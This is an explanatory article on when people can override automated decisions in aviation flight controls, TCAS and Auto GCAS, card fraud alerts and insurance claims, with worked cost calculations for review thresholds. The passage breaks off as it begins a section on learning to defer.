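# Human override of automated decisions in aviation, fraud detection and insurance claims

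## Three kinds of automated decision and where people can step in

In automated decision-making, computers choose an action, such as moving an aircraft's control surfaces, refusing a card payment or denying an insurance claim, with little or no human involvement in the individual case. Some systems follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, while others apply statistical models fitted to past data. In aviation, banking and insurance, a person can usually override the machine to some extent, by stopping or replacing its decision before it takes effect or while its effects can still be changed.

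Regulators tend to call this power human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. A person can meet part of this definition but not the rest. A disconnect button does not help a pilot who has not noticed the fault, and a claims reviewer who suspects an error may have no time to investigate it. Effective oversight depends largely on how a decision moves through the system and how long a person can still change it.

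### An airliner

Suppose an air traffic controller clears a flight to climb to 35,000 feet. The pilot selects the new altitude on a cockpit panel, and the autopilot flies the climb. It calculates how far to raise the nose, tracks the altitude and levels off at 35,000 feet, making many small corrections to keep the aircraft on the path the crew chose.

On a conventional aircraft, the pilot's controls connect mechanically to the control surfaces on the wings and tail, while on a fly-by-wire aircraft they connect through computers. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes the system Airbus has used since the A320 entered service in 1988. The pilot moves a sidestick, and the flight control computers interpret the movement and move the surfaces as far as necessary to produce the change of path the pilot wants. When the autopilot is on, the flight control computers follow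 its commands instead. The autopilot runs on two computers, and the flight controls run on five to seven separate ones. Disconnecting the autopilot therefore removes one layer of automation but leaves the flight control computers in place.

In an Airbus's normal mode, that remaining layer holds level flight when the pilot lets go of the stick and retrims the aircraft when the speed changes, according to *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary. It also provides flight envelope protection, which stops the aircraft from exceeding limits of speed, attitude or angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air; if it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The nose will not rise more than 30 degrees or drop more than 15, and the angle of attack stops at a fixed maximum even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.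 Boeing's 777 resists commands that would exceed its limits by making the controls increasingly hard to move, but a pilot who applies enough force can override it.

Flight control computers work too fast for a pilot to check each command, so Airbus has computers do much of the checking. Each flight control computer has a command channel, which calculates the commands, and a monitoring channel with different software. If their results differ significantly, the computer disconnects itself from the controls and a standby takes over almost instantly. The crew gets a warning when failures change how the aircraft will respond. After enough failures, the aircraft loses its protections in stages, until in direct law, the most basic electronic mode, the control surfaces follow the stick directly.

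Pilots are responsible for overriding the autopilot. US airworthiness law, in the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, requires a quick-disconnect control on each pilot's control wheel or equivalent, and a distinct light and sound when the autopilot disengages. It also forbids designs in which the autopilot creates a hazard when a pilot pushes against it.

Manufacturers must show that a pilot can recover from an autopilot failure, in tests that include a deliberate delay. *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), normally allows at least one second for the pilot to recognize a sudden fault. The pilot then waits three more seconds before acting in climb, cruise or descent, but only one on approach, where the FAA assumes the pilot is paying closer attention. Below about 80 feet, it assumes an immediate reaction. So the aircraft must remain recoverable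 after roughly four seconds of uncorrected error in cruise and two on approach. These delays are test conditions and don't measure how quickly a surprised crew would react. Slow faults are harder to catch, and the FAA accepts that a gentle sideways drift in cruise may go unnoticed for a significant time unless an alert sounds.

Autopilot and fly-by-wire are both routine. Barry (2018), in *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?*, examined a year of data from one fleet of Airbus A319s, covering about 14,000 flights that averaged just under 72 minutes in the air. Nearly 80 percent of them involved only about four minutes of manual flying, including takeoff and landing. Airlines operated 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). IATA's separate counts for the fly-by-wire A320 family, A350, A380 and Boeing 787 add up to about 15.6 million flights,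 or some 40 percent. The real fly-by-wire share is higher, because these counts omit other types such as the A330 and the 777.

### A card payment

When a customer taps a card in a shop, the shop's system sends a request across a card network to the bank that issued the card, and the bank has to answer while the customer waits at the till. PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud* describes how a model on the Visa network checks the request on its way for more than 500 attributes that may point to fraud. Visa says this takes about a millisecond and that the model draws on up to two years of the account's history. One sign of possible fraud, in Visa's example, is a purchase in Munich at the same time as one in Moncton, Canada.

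The output is a risk score, which does not approve or refuse a payment by itself. The bank combines the score with its own rules, such as declining any payment above a certain score from a certain kind of merchant. It can approve the payment, decline it, or hold or flag it for follow-up. Visa sells software that applies such rules during authorization and creates fraud alerts within seconds. An alert marks a case or condition for a person's attention. People usually have the most influence over a payment before it arrives, when they choose the rules and thresholds.

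Morar, Baber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Drilling into dashboards* that card fraud analysis is almost entirely automated. Analysts handle the cases that are suspicious enough to trigger an alert but too uncertain for an automatic response. The computer proposes a known fraud pattern, and the analyst decides whether the proposal is right and what to do. In the researchers' experiment, participants adjusted their decisions to the confidence the computer displayed, and opened extra information windows even when they did not need to.

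No bank could have a person check every payment before it goes through, because there are too many. Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports 257.5 billion transactions on its networks in the year to September 2025, an average of more than 8,000 a second.

### An insurance claim

Health insurers can rule on the same treatment both before and after it is given. They decide whether to cover it in prior authorization, then whether and how much to pay in claims review. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the US health policy research organization KFF, treats these as distinct steps with similar decision-making and similar rights of appeal.

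A health insurance claim typically arrives as an electronic form with codes for the diagnosis and the service. Software applies rules to check whether the patient was covered on the date of the service, whether the plan includes the service, and whether anything is missing. A claim that passes can go straight to payment. If a claim depends on medical necessity, meaning whether the patient's condition justifies the treatment under the plan, the insurer may send the file to a nurse or doctor. In property and motor insurance, the comparable role belongs to an adjuster, who assesses the damage and how much the insurer owes for it under the policy.

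Insurers have long used decision trees to generate approvals. Newer AI systems learn from past claims to predict what the coverage decision should be, and KFF notes that they can help make these decisions, often with no human involvement. In 2025, many insurers pledged to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues. The pledge does not cover denials on purely administrative grounds, such as a plan exclusion.

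If an insurer denies a claim, the patient can first appeal to the insurer. Patients with private coverage in the United States can then appeal to a reviewer independent of the plan.

In a survey of 93 health insurers in 16 states by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the US state regulators' body, 84 percent reported using AI or machine learning. This is the best recent figure, but it doesn't measure how many decisions machines make. KFF reports that the insurers' uses ranged from disease management programs to prior authorization, so an insurer could count toward the 84 percent even if software settled none of its claims.

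### In the loop, on the loop, and after the fact

A person is in the loop when the machine's decision takes effect only after that person acts on it, as when a doctor must sign a denial or an analyst must release a held payment. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can step in, as a pilot does with an autopilot. Some writers use "in the loop" more loosely. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies it to any AI system that includes human feedback or intervention in its operation, which would include the pilot as well. The stricter usage is helpful because it separates systems that wait if the person does nothing, such as one holding a payment, from systems that carry on, such as a faulty autopilot turning an aircraft.

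For most card payments nobody is in either position, and the customer can only complain afterwards. An appeal is a request by the affected person to have a decision reviewed after it was made. A bank or insurer can arrange for an override, but an appeal depends on a cardholder or patient knowing about the decision and having the energy to contest it. Airline passengers cannot appeal an automated decision during a flight.

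| Decision | Where a person can step in | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control computers limit a pilot's command | Airbus: no routine opening; Boeing 777: the pilot pushes harder | Fractions of a second |
| Autopilot fails on approach | Pilot disconnects or overpowers it | About 2 seconds' delay in FAA tests |
| Autopilot fails in cruise | Pilot disconnects or overpowers it | About 4 seconds' delay in FAA tests |
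| Model scores a card payment | Nobody, until after the automatic answer | About a millisecond |
| Bank holds a payment | Analyst releases or refuses it | From seconds after the alert until the bank decides |
| Claim goes to clinical or adjuster review | Reviewer approves or denies | Usually days |
| Insurer denies a claim | Patient appeals to the insurer, then to an outside reviewer | Usually weeks |

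A false positive occurs when the machine detects a problem that doesn't exist, for example when it declines an honest purchase, flags a genuine insurance claim as fraud, or warns of a stall while the aircraft is flying normally. The base rate is the share of all cases that actually have the problem. When the base rate is low, even an accurate detector's alerts are mostly false positives.

In a hypothetical set of a million payments, 1,000 are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1 percent. A model catches 90 percent of the frauds but also flags 1 percent of the honest payments. It therefore flags 900 frauds and 9,990 honest payments, so an analyst who opens a flagged case will find fraud about one time in twelve.

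Base rates in aviation are orders of magnitude lower. Traverse and colleagues cite the certification standard that any catastrophic combination of failures must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. IATA counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, across 38.7 million flights in 2025. A pilot on the loop may therefore go a whole career without seeing the event they are watching for.

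### Bainbridge's argument about monitoring and skill

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asked what happens to people in that position. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. The EDPS still relies on her paper to explain why oversight fails.

Her argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so tries to remove them from the system, automating every task that can be specified well enough. Operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks have nothing else in common, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone perform them. Operators must also deal with the designer's own mistakes, which remain in the system.

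The work left to people is mostly checking that the automatic system works properly and taking over, or calling someone who can, when it does not.

It is hard for people to monitor a system that rarely fails. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance, dating back to Norman Mackworth's work in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore detect rare faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control.

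Bainbridge also argues on logical grounds that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes these decisions faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria, so nobody can check them in real time by working through them again. The operator can at most judge whether a result looks acceptable, and if human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve it.

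Taking over is harder still because it requires abilities that operators rarely use while the automation is running. Manual skill fades without use, especially fine timing. A once-expert operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, then struggle to tell whether the fault or his own inputs are causing the oscillation. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and classroom teaching without practice does not replace it. Operators also lose track of the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once after a long quiet spell has minimal information to go on. Something has usually gone wrong by the time anyone needs to take over, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less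 busy than average.

The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also thought the choice between a human and an automatic response should depend on the time available, a rule that is relevant to who should have final authority.

Some parts of this argument have stronger support than others. The point about leftover tasks is close to a matter of logic. The half-hour limit comes from tasks in which almost nothing happened, and an airline cockpit is busier than that. Barry argues that an autopilot frees pilots to keep track of navigation and other traffic, and that automation has probably contributed to the marked improvement in safety with each new generation of aircraft. Bainbridge reports simulator work in which an autopilot improved overall control in a complex cockpit, though manual control did better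 on a single simple task. This is all consistent with her argument, because automation can make flying safer overall and still make the pilot's remaining job harder. The FAA has long relied on pilots to monitor the automation. An older FAA policy document, *ANM-99-01*, quotes guidance that at least one pilot should monitor the aircraft and its autopilot at all times. It bases that expectation partly on training and procedures and partly on dedicated failure warnings, but only the warnings answer Bainbridge's objection.

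Recent evidence that automation erodes pilots' manual flying skills is suggestive but rather thin. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade press report, relays a conference talk by the training specialist Sunjoo Advani. When Advani's team asked a senior instructor to fly straight and level in direct law, the instructor struggled. At one airline, 25 to 30 percent of pilots began using a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. In the survey, airlines also said that pilots avoid practicing by hand for fear of showing up in flight data monitoring. These observations come from a few places and lack a comparison group of pilots who had flown with less automation.

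*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) reports a more controlled test, run for the FAA. The researchers put 24 airline pilots through seven simulator scenarios. Eight were flying regularly, eight had been away for six to twelve months and eight for one to two years. Knowledge of how the autopilot and flight management systems work appeared to fade more readily than other knowledge, and pilots' ability to gather and combine information suffered more than their planning or communication. These results fit Bainbridge's claim about disuse, but the study compared pilots by their time away from flying altogether, so it cannot show how years of flying with the autopilot on affect a pilot who never stops flying.

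Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to banks and insurers. Fraud analysts have many cases to review, and Bainbridge acknowledged that operators who handle frequent alarms all day gain plenty of experience. But analysts are still left with the tasks that can't be automated, such as judging alerts too ambiguous for an automatic response. They also can't fully check the software's work, since no analyst can recalculate a score built from 500 attributes. Analysts and claims reviewers gain experience with the cases the software sends them, but may seldom see the ones it settles alone.

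## Deciding whether the person or the machine has the last word

When both a person and a machine can act, the designer has to decide whose command prevails if they conflict. Bainbridge thought this should depend largely on time. In a process plant, she argued, the machine should shut the process down wherever doing so is simple and cheap. A false alarm then means some lost production, and nobody has to diagnose anything in a hurry.

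Some processes can't just stop. Bainbridge's example is an aircraft in the air, which the crew or the automation has to stabilize instead. A manual response is good enough if the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds and without warning, as it can in a pressurized water nuclear reactor, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever that costs. She concluded that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For failures that are fast but leave a little more time to react, operators can gain time with a few heavily drilled reactions, which they must practice often on a realistic simulator. If the emergency needs more actions than a person can fit into the time, the machine should take some of them.

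This rule determines whether the person or the machine responds to a failure. It helps less when both respond and disagree, or when the person has noticed something in those few seconds that the machine has no sensor for. Aircraft designers have had to deal with both problems.

### Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's soft ones

Pilots call the limits of Airbus's flight envelope protection "hard limits" because no pilot can exceed them in normal mode. According to Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus*, an explainer for pilots, the crew also cannot select direct law, the mode without these protections, so they have no ordinary way to take back authority. Boeing's design philosophy instead gives the pilot final authority. The 777 has "soft stops," meaning resistance that the pilot can overcome by force. According to Airways' *Airbus Flight Laws*, the 787 and the 747-8 have soft stops too,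 along with visual and spoken warnings. In an emergency, a pilot can push through a soft stop and take the aircraft beyond what its designers intended.

One argument for hard limits is that they can prevent loss of control in flight. Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) describes this as a leading cause of accidents since the dawn of aviation, and says it can follow when an aircraft leaves its flight envelope and the correction comes too late or not at all. A hard limit makes the correction without waiting for the pilot. It also helps pilots who do react, since a pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the wing's maximum lift without having to feel for the point where it stalls.

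Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (1999) presents the opposing case, made by Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who directed aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union. Airbus limits the load on the aircraft to 2.5 G, or 2.5 times the force of gravity. Rogers wanted pilots to be able to exceed that limit because an airliner's structure should hold up to about 3.8 G, and he remarked that "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact." Pilots who agreed with him cited a China Airlines Boeing 747 that went into a high-speed upset over the Pacific in 1985, when the crew pulled well over 2.5 G to save the aircraft.

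That example supports hard limits almost as well, since limits on bank and speed exist to keep an aircraft out of such an upset. The extra load is also available only at higher speeds. The lift a wing can produce grows with the square of airspeed, so an aircraft flying at less than about 1.6 times its stalling speed will stall before it reaches 2.5 G. On approach, at a typical 1.3 times the stalling speed, it can pull at most about 1.7 G, and a pilot who pulls harder than that will stall the aircraft without gaining any extra climb. Rogers's argument therefore holds for a rather narrow set of cases, in which a fast aircraft meets an obstacle that the crew sees late and the difference between 2.5 and 3.8 G is enough to clear it. In those cases, though, he is right that the pilot has decisive information that the flight control computer lacks.

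Hard limits are only as reliable as the data they use. In 2008, false angle-of-attack readings led the computers of a Qantas A330 to pitch it down in cruise. Boeing has not always kept to its own philosophy of giving pilots the last word, since software on the 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' commands.

Airbus and Boeing may differ less than their slogans suggest. In *More on the difference between Airbus and Boeing control systems* (2013), a letter published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, a reader who appears to be an airline pilot argues that all jets have systems that warn or resist the pilot at the edges of the flight envelope. The reader adds that Airbus has somewhat more of these systems, set to act slightly earlier, and that both makers' aircraft throttle back automatically when they fly too fast. This is only one person's account. Designers decide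 separately for each limit whether the pilot can exceed it.

### Two sets of instructions over Überlingen

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) leaves the controls to the pilots. Units on nearby aircraft exchange signals and first alert each crew to the other aircraft. If the conflict continues, the units issue resolution advisories, which are coordinated instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

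On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were on crossing tracks at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both. The air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed what followed in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

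The controller noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the required separation. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he began telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly, a message that took almost eight seconds. As it ended, the Tupolev's pilot pushed the nose down. In the same second, TCAS issued a climb advisory to the Tupolev and a descend advisory to the Boeing.

The Boeing crew descended. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight said TCAS was calling for a climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls pulled back, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed forward again. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS called for a faster climb, and the copilot again told the crew. The aircraft collided at 34,890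 feet, both still descending, and everyone on board died.

Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it, but each crew followed a different one. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the tracks crossed, so it would have passed roughly that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The collision would also not have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS, according to a passage from the investigation quoted in *Überlingen*, an article on the blog of MiGFlug, a company that sells jet flights.

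The Tupolev crew had no clear rule to follow. The BFU found that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and MiGFlug notes that the system's pilot guide called it a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. Albright (2012) points out in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that US regulations already gave TCAS priority, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets common standards, did not address conflicts between TCAS and controllers. Albright also describes an earlier conflict of this kind, in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller's instruction contradicted TCAS.

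According to MiGFlug, ICAO amended its rules in November 2003 so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. Part of the reason is that TCAS had better information than the controller. It used signals between the two aircraft, while he told the Tupolev crew that the traffic was ahead to their right when it was on their left. The Boeing crew did not report its TCAS descent to him until 13 seconds before the collision.

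Coordination is the other part, and I think the more important one. Each crew's advisory relies on the other crew following theirs, so a pilot who uses independent judgment can make the other crew's correct response dangerous. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's conclusion that the only procedure TCAS allows after an advisory is to follow it, even if that means departing from a controller's instructions or the normal right-of-way rules. The pilot still has to move the controls, but TCAS makes the final decision.

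### Systems that act when the pilot cannot

An unconscious pilot cannot follow a TCAS advisory. Hard maneuvers in a fighter can drain blood from the pilot's brain and make the pilot pass out. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), this causes an average of 12 seconds of complete incapacitation followed by 15 seconds of recovery. Other pilots stay awake but lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

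Lockheed developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force and NASA. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, the system in the F-16 takes over as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 G until the ground is no longer a threat. The system acts without waiting for the pilot's consent, but the pilot can override it.

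The system acts so late that it rarely conflicts with the pilot, who will normally have pulled up already if aware of the ground. Fighter pilots also fly low on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up could ruin a mission. NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy* describes low-level test flights through West Virginia in 2019 to confirm that the F-35's version gave no false collision warnings.

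In 2022 the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, and The Aviationist was still citing that count in November 2025. Some of the F-22 cases are debatable. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed accepted only one of them. In that case, in June 2020, a disoriented pilot had rolled to 135 degrees at about 600 miles per hour with the nose falling, and the software finished recovering the aircraft about 2,600 feet above the ground. In a 2016 case that the Air Force also counts, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft without further help. The alert may well have saved a life, but the case doesn't show the benefit of letting the machine take control.

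The US Navy's Super Hornets have so far had only a warning system, but Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will begin installing the automatic version. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports that Israel's defense ministry signed a contract in December 2026 for a system on its F-16s that takes over even if the pilot has passed out.

Garmin's Emergency Autoland applies the same idea to an entire landing. By June 2026, more than 2,000 airplanes had it, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). Any occupant can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start itself if the pilot stops responding. It picks an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

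Emergency Autoland has some serious limitations. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* warns other pilots that the system does not check notices of closed runways, does not see or avoid other traffic and will not change its route on a controller's instructions. Controllers have to move other aircraft out of its way. Garmin could justify these limitations because it assumed that a flight that has lost its pilot has a low chance of ending well, as Phil Straub, who heads its aviation division, told The Air Current. On that basis, regulators accepted a lower standard of reliability than they require of automatic landing systems on airliners.

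Autoland assumes that the pilot is incapacitated, but in its first real emergency both pilots were conscious. On December 20, 2025, a King Air B200 carrying only its two pilots lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency systems engaged automatically, announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and headed for an airport near Denver. The pilots could have switched Autoland off but chose to leave it on, and it landed the plane safely. In a statement carried by King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, the operator cited cloud, mountains, icing and the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and said the crew had been ready to take over if the system malfunctioned.

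The pilots had the last word and used it to let Autoland continue. It is hard to judge from one good landing whether that was wise. In its safety case, Garmin compared Autoland with having no pilot, but the choice that day was between Autoland and two capable pilots in bad conditions. The crew also had less information and control than supervisors should have. The Air Current found that the flight manual does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again. The pilots also could not change radio frequency without canceling the whole system, which the operator called "all-or-nothing." A design that let them take back the radio while Autoland kept flying would have suited them better, but Garmin had been more worried about frantic passengers touching the controls.

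### Authority in one direction

Auto GCAS has authority only to pull an aircraft away from the ground. Banks and insurers can limit a machine similarly by letting it take one kind of action on its own and reserving the opposite or more drastic kind for a person.

An insurer might let software approve claims but never deny them. If the software wrongly approves a claim, the insurer that chose it loses money. If it wrongly denies one, a patient who had no say in that choice may go without treatment and may never appeal. The US insurers that pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials accepted a version of this arrangement, and some states have put similar limits into law.

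The software still plays a part in denials under this arrangement, because it determines which claims reach a reviewer, and the reviewer may know that the software did not approve them. Nobody routinely reviews the approvals, so an insurer has to check a sample to find mistaken ones.

The same evidence can justify a temporary hold on a payment but not closing the account. Suppose the probability of fraud is p, stopping a fraud saves L dollars, and acting against an honest customer costs h dollars in delay, lost business and distress. Acting is worthwhile on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × h, that is, when p is greater than h / (h + L).

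If a fraud would cost $500 and a mistaken hold costs $10, the bank should hold the payment whenever the chance of fraud is above about 2 percent. If wrongly closing an account costs the customer $4,500, through bounced bills and lost access to wages, and closing it would prevent the same $500 loss, the threshold rises to 90 percent. These figures are invented to show how far apart the two thresholds can be. In the earlier example of a million payments, about one flagged payment in twelve, or 8 percent, was fraudulent. That is well above the threshold for holding a payment but far below the threshold for closing an account.

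Like Bainbridge's low-harm shutdown, a bank's hold on a payment stops the process while a person finds out more. Someone has to review it soon, though, because a delay that is a nuisance at the supermarket can make a buyer lose a house if the payment is the deposit, and a hold that nobody reviews amounts to a refusal. Asking the customer doesn't always resolve the matter, since scam victims sometimes override a bank's warnings and insist on paying.

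### Questions that settle the choice

The first consideration is how much time there is to respond. If a correct response has to begin within a second or two, a person will often be too slow. But a short deadline does not make the machine's judgment any better, so people have to do their part beforehand, when they set the limits, test the sensors and decide what the machine may do alone.

When there is more time, who should have the last word depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. A bank can release a held payment within minutes, so it can tolerate many mistaken holds. An insurer can reverse a denied claim months later, but it cannot undo the delay's effects on the patient. Designers can sometimes avoid the dispute over authority by making an action easier to reverse, for instance by having software suspend a payment instead of rejecting it.

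How serious an error is depends on what would have happened otherwise. An automatic landing system that fails one time in a hundred would be unacceptable on an ordinary flight, but it would greatly improve the chances of passengers whose only pilot has collapsed. This is a reason to tie the system's authority to the pilot's condition. The King Air flight showed that a system can misjudge that condition, so a capable pilot still needs a way to take back control.

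The choice is hardest when the person and the machine each have information the other lacks. A flight control computer measures the angle of attack far more precisely than a pilot can feel it, but the pilot may see a mountain. Claims software can compare a file with millions of others, while the patient's doctor may know why this patient cannot take the usual drug. Sometimes a designer can give the machine the missing information, as Auto GCAS does by supplying the flight computer with a terrain map, and this largely removes the conflict. If the information cannot reach the machine in time, the person who has it needs the power to override. At Überlingen the Tupolev crew had that power, but neither they nor the controller knew that the Boeing was already descending.

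## Choosing which cases a person reviews

People can override only the decisions that reach them. When a bank decides most payments automatically, the minimum risk score that triggers an alert determines which payments analysts review and how many analysts the bank needs.

### How many alerts a low base rate produces

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model flags 800 of the frauds and 0.5 percent of the 999,000 legitimate payments, or 4,995. That makes 5,795 alerts a day, of which about 14 percent are fraud. If an analyst reviews 60 alerts a day, one every eight minutes of an eight-hour shift, the bank needs about 97 analysts. No one reviews the 200 frauds that the model misses.

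The number of analysts needed depends heavily on how long each review takes. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift, or 18 alerts per analyst per day. At that pace, the same alerts would require 322 analysts.

Catching more fraud quickly gets expensive because analysts have to review many more alerts. The model in the first section's example caught 900 frauds and produced 10,890 alerts. If a stricter setting of the same model catches 800 frauds with 5,795 alerts, the looser setting catches 100 more frauds but adds 5,095 alerts. Only about 2 percent of the added alerts are fraud, and the bank would need another 85 analysts to review them. The fraud rate across all alerts doesn't show how low the rate is among the added ones, so a bank considering a lower threshold should look at the added alerts separately.

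Real card data give similar figures. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* tests four models on a public set of 284,807 card transactions, 0.172 percent of them fraudulent. With thresholds set to flag at most 1 percent of legitimate transactions, the models caught 79 to 83 percent of the fraud, but no more than 19 percent of any model's alerts were correct. Vorobyev and Krivitskaya (2022), in *Reducing false positives in bank anti-fraud systems based on rule induction*, cite an average of one fraud per five blocked transactions.

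### Which cases are worth a reviewer's time

The bank can approve a payment, block it, or pay someone to review it. The cheapest choice depends on p, the probability that the payment is fraudulent. Suppose a fraud that goes through costs the bank L = $500, blocking a good payment costs C = $20, and a review costs r = $4. These figures are invented, but the review cost is realistic, since Vorobyev and Krivitskaya put the cost of handling a blocked payment at 1.5 to 5 euros.

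On average, approving costs p × L and blocking costs (1 − p) × C. Under the previous section's rule for holds, the bank with no reviewers should block when p is above 20 / 520, or 3.8 percent.

A reviewer who never makes a mistake replaces either of those costs with r:

- Review is cheaper than approval when r < p × L, so p must be above 4 / 500, or 0.8 percent.
- Review is cheaper than blocking when r < (1 − p) × C. Then 1 − p must be above 4 / 20, so p must be below 80 percent.

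A perfect reviewer is therefore worth using when r is less than both p × L and (1 − p) × C, which here means when p is between 0.8 and 80 percent. The bank should approve automatically below this range, called the review band, and block automatically above it.

Now suppose the reviewer misses 20 percent of frauds and wrongly blocks 10 percent of good payments. The cost of a review has to include those errors:

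r + 0.2 × p × L + 0.1 × (1 − p) × C = 4 + 100p + 2(1 − p) = 6 + 98p

- Review is cheaper than approval when 6 + 98p < 500p, so p must be above 6 / 402, or about 1.5 percent.
- Review is cheaper than blocking when 6 + 98p < 20 − 20p, so p must be below 14 / 118, or about 11.9 percent.

| Probability of fraud | Approve | Block | Perfect reviewer | Fallible reviewer | Cheapest with the fallible reviewer |
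|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.00 | $19.80 | $4.00 | $6.98 | Approve |
| 5% | $25.00 | $19.00 | $4.00 | $10.90 | Review |
| 14% | $70.00 | $17.20 | $4.00 | $19.72 | Block |
| 50% | $250.00 | $10.00 | $4.00 | $55.00 | Block |

The reviewer's mistakes barely change the lower limit, but they reduce the upper limit from 80 percent to about 12 percent. When half the payments are fraudulent, the frauds this reviewer lets through cost $50 per case, while blocking every payment costs only $10 per case.

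The 5,795 alerts in the earlier example have an average fraud risk of 14 percent, just above the fallible reviewer's band. Blocking them all would cost $99,900 a day in harm to legitimate customers. Reviewing them all would cost $113,170 a day with fallible reviewers and $23,180 with perfect ones. Because the alerts' risk scores vary, the bank would do better to block the riskiest payments and have people review those in the band.

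The band depends heavily on the cost of a wrongful block. That cost might be $20 for a customer who just pays with another card. If it is $200, the same fallible reviewer is worth using when the chance of fraud is between 5.7 and 62.9 percent. If the software has no authority to block, as when an insurer lets it approve claims but never deny them, the band has no upper limit and a person reviews every case above the lower one. The band also depends on the size of the payment. With only $50 at stake, even a perfect reviewer isn't worth $4 until the chance of fraud reaches 8 percent.

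All this assumes that the bank knows p, but a score that looks accurate in testing can be far off in use. Vorobyev and Krivitskaya tried automatically generated fraud rules in a large bank's live system. On average, 50 percent of a rule's hits were correct on test data, but only 10 percent in live operation. An error of that size in p would be enough to put a payment on the wrong side of the upper limit.

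### Learning to defer

Using the review band assumes that every reviewer is equally good at every kind of case. Learning to defer avoids that assumption by training a model to select which cases go to a person, using records of where people and the machine have each made mistakes.

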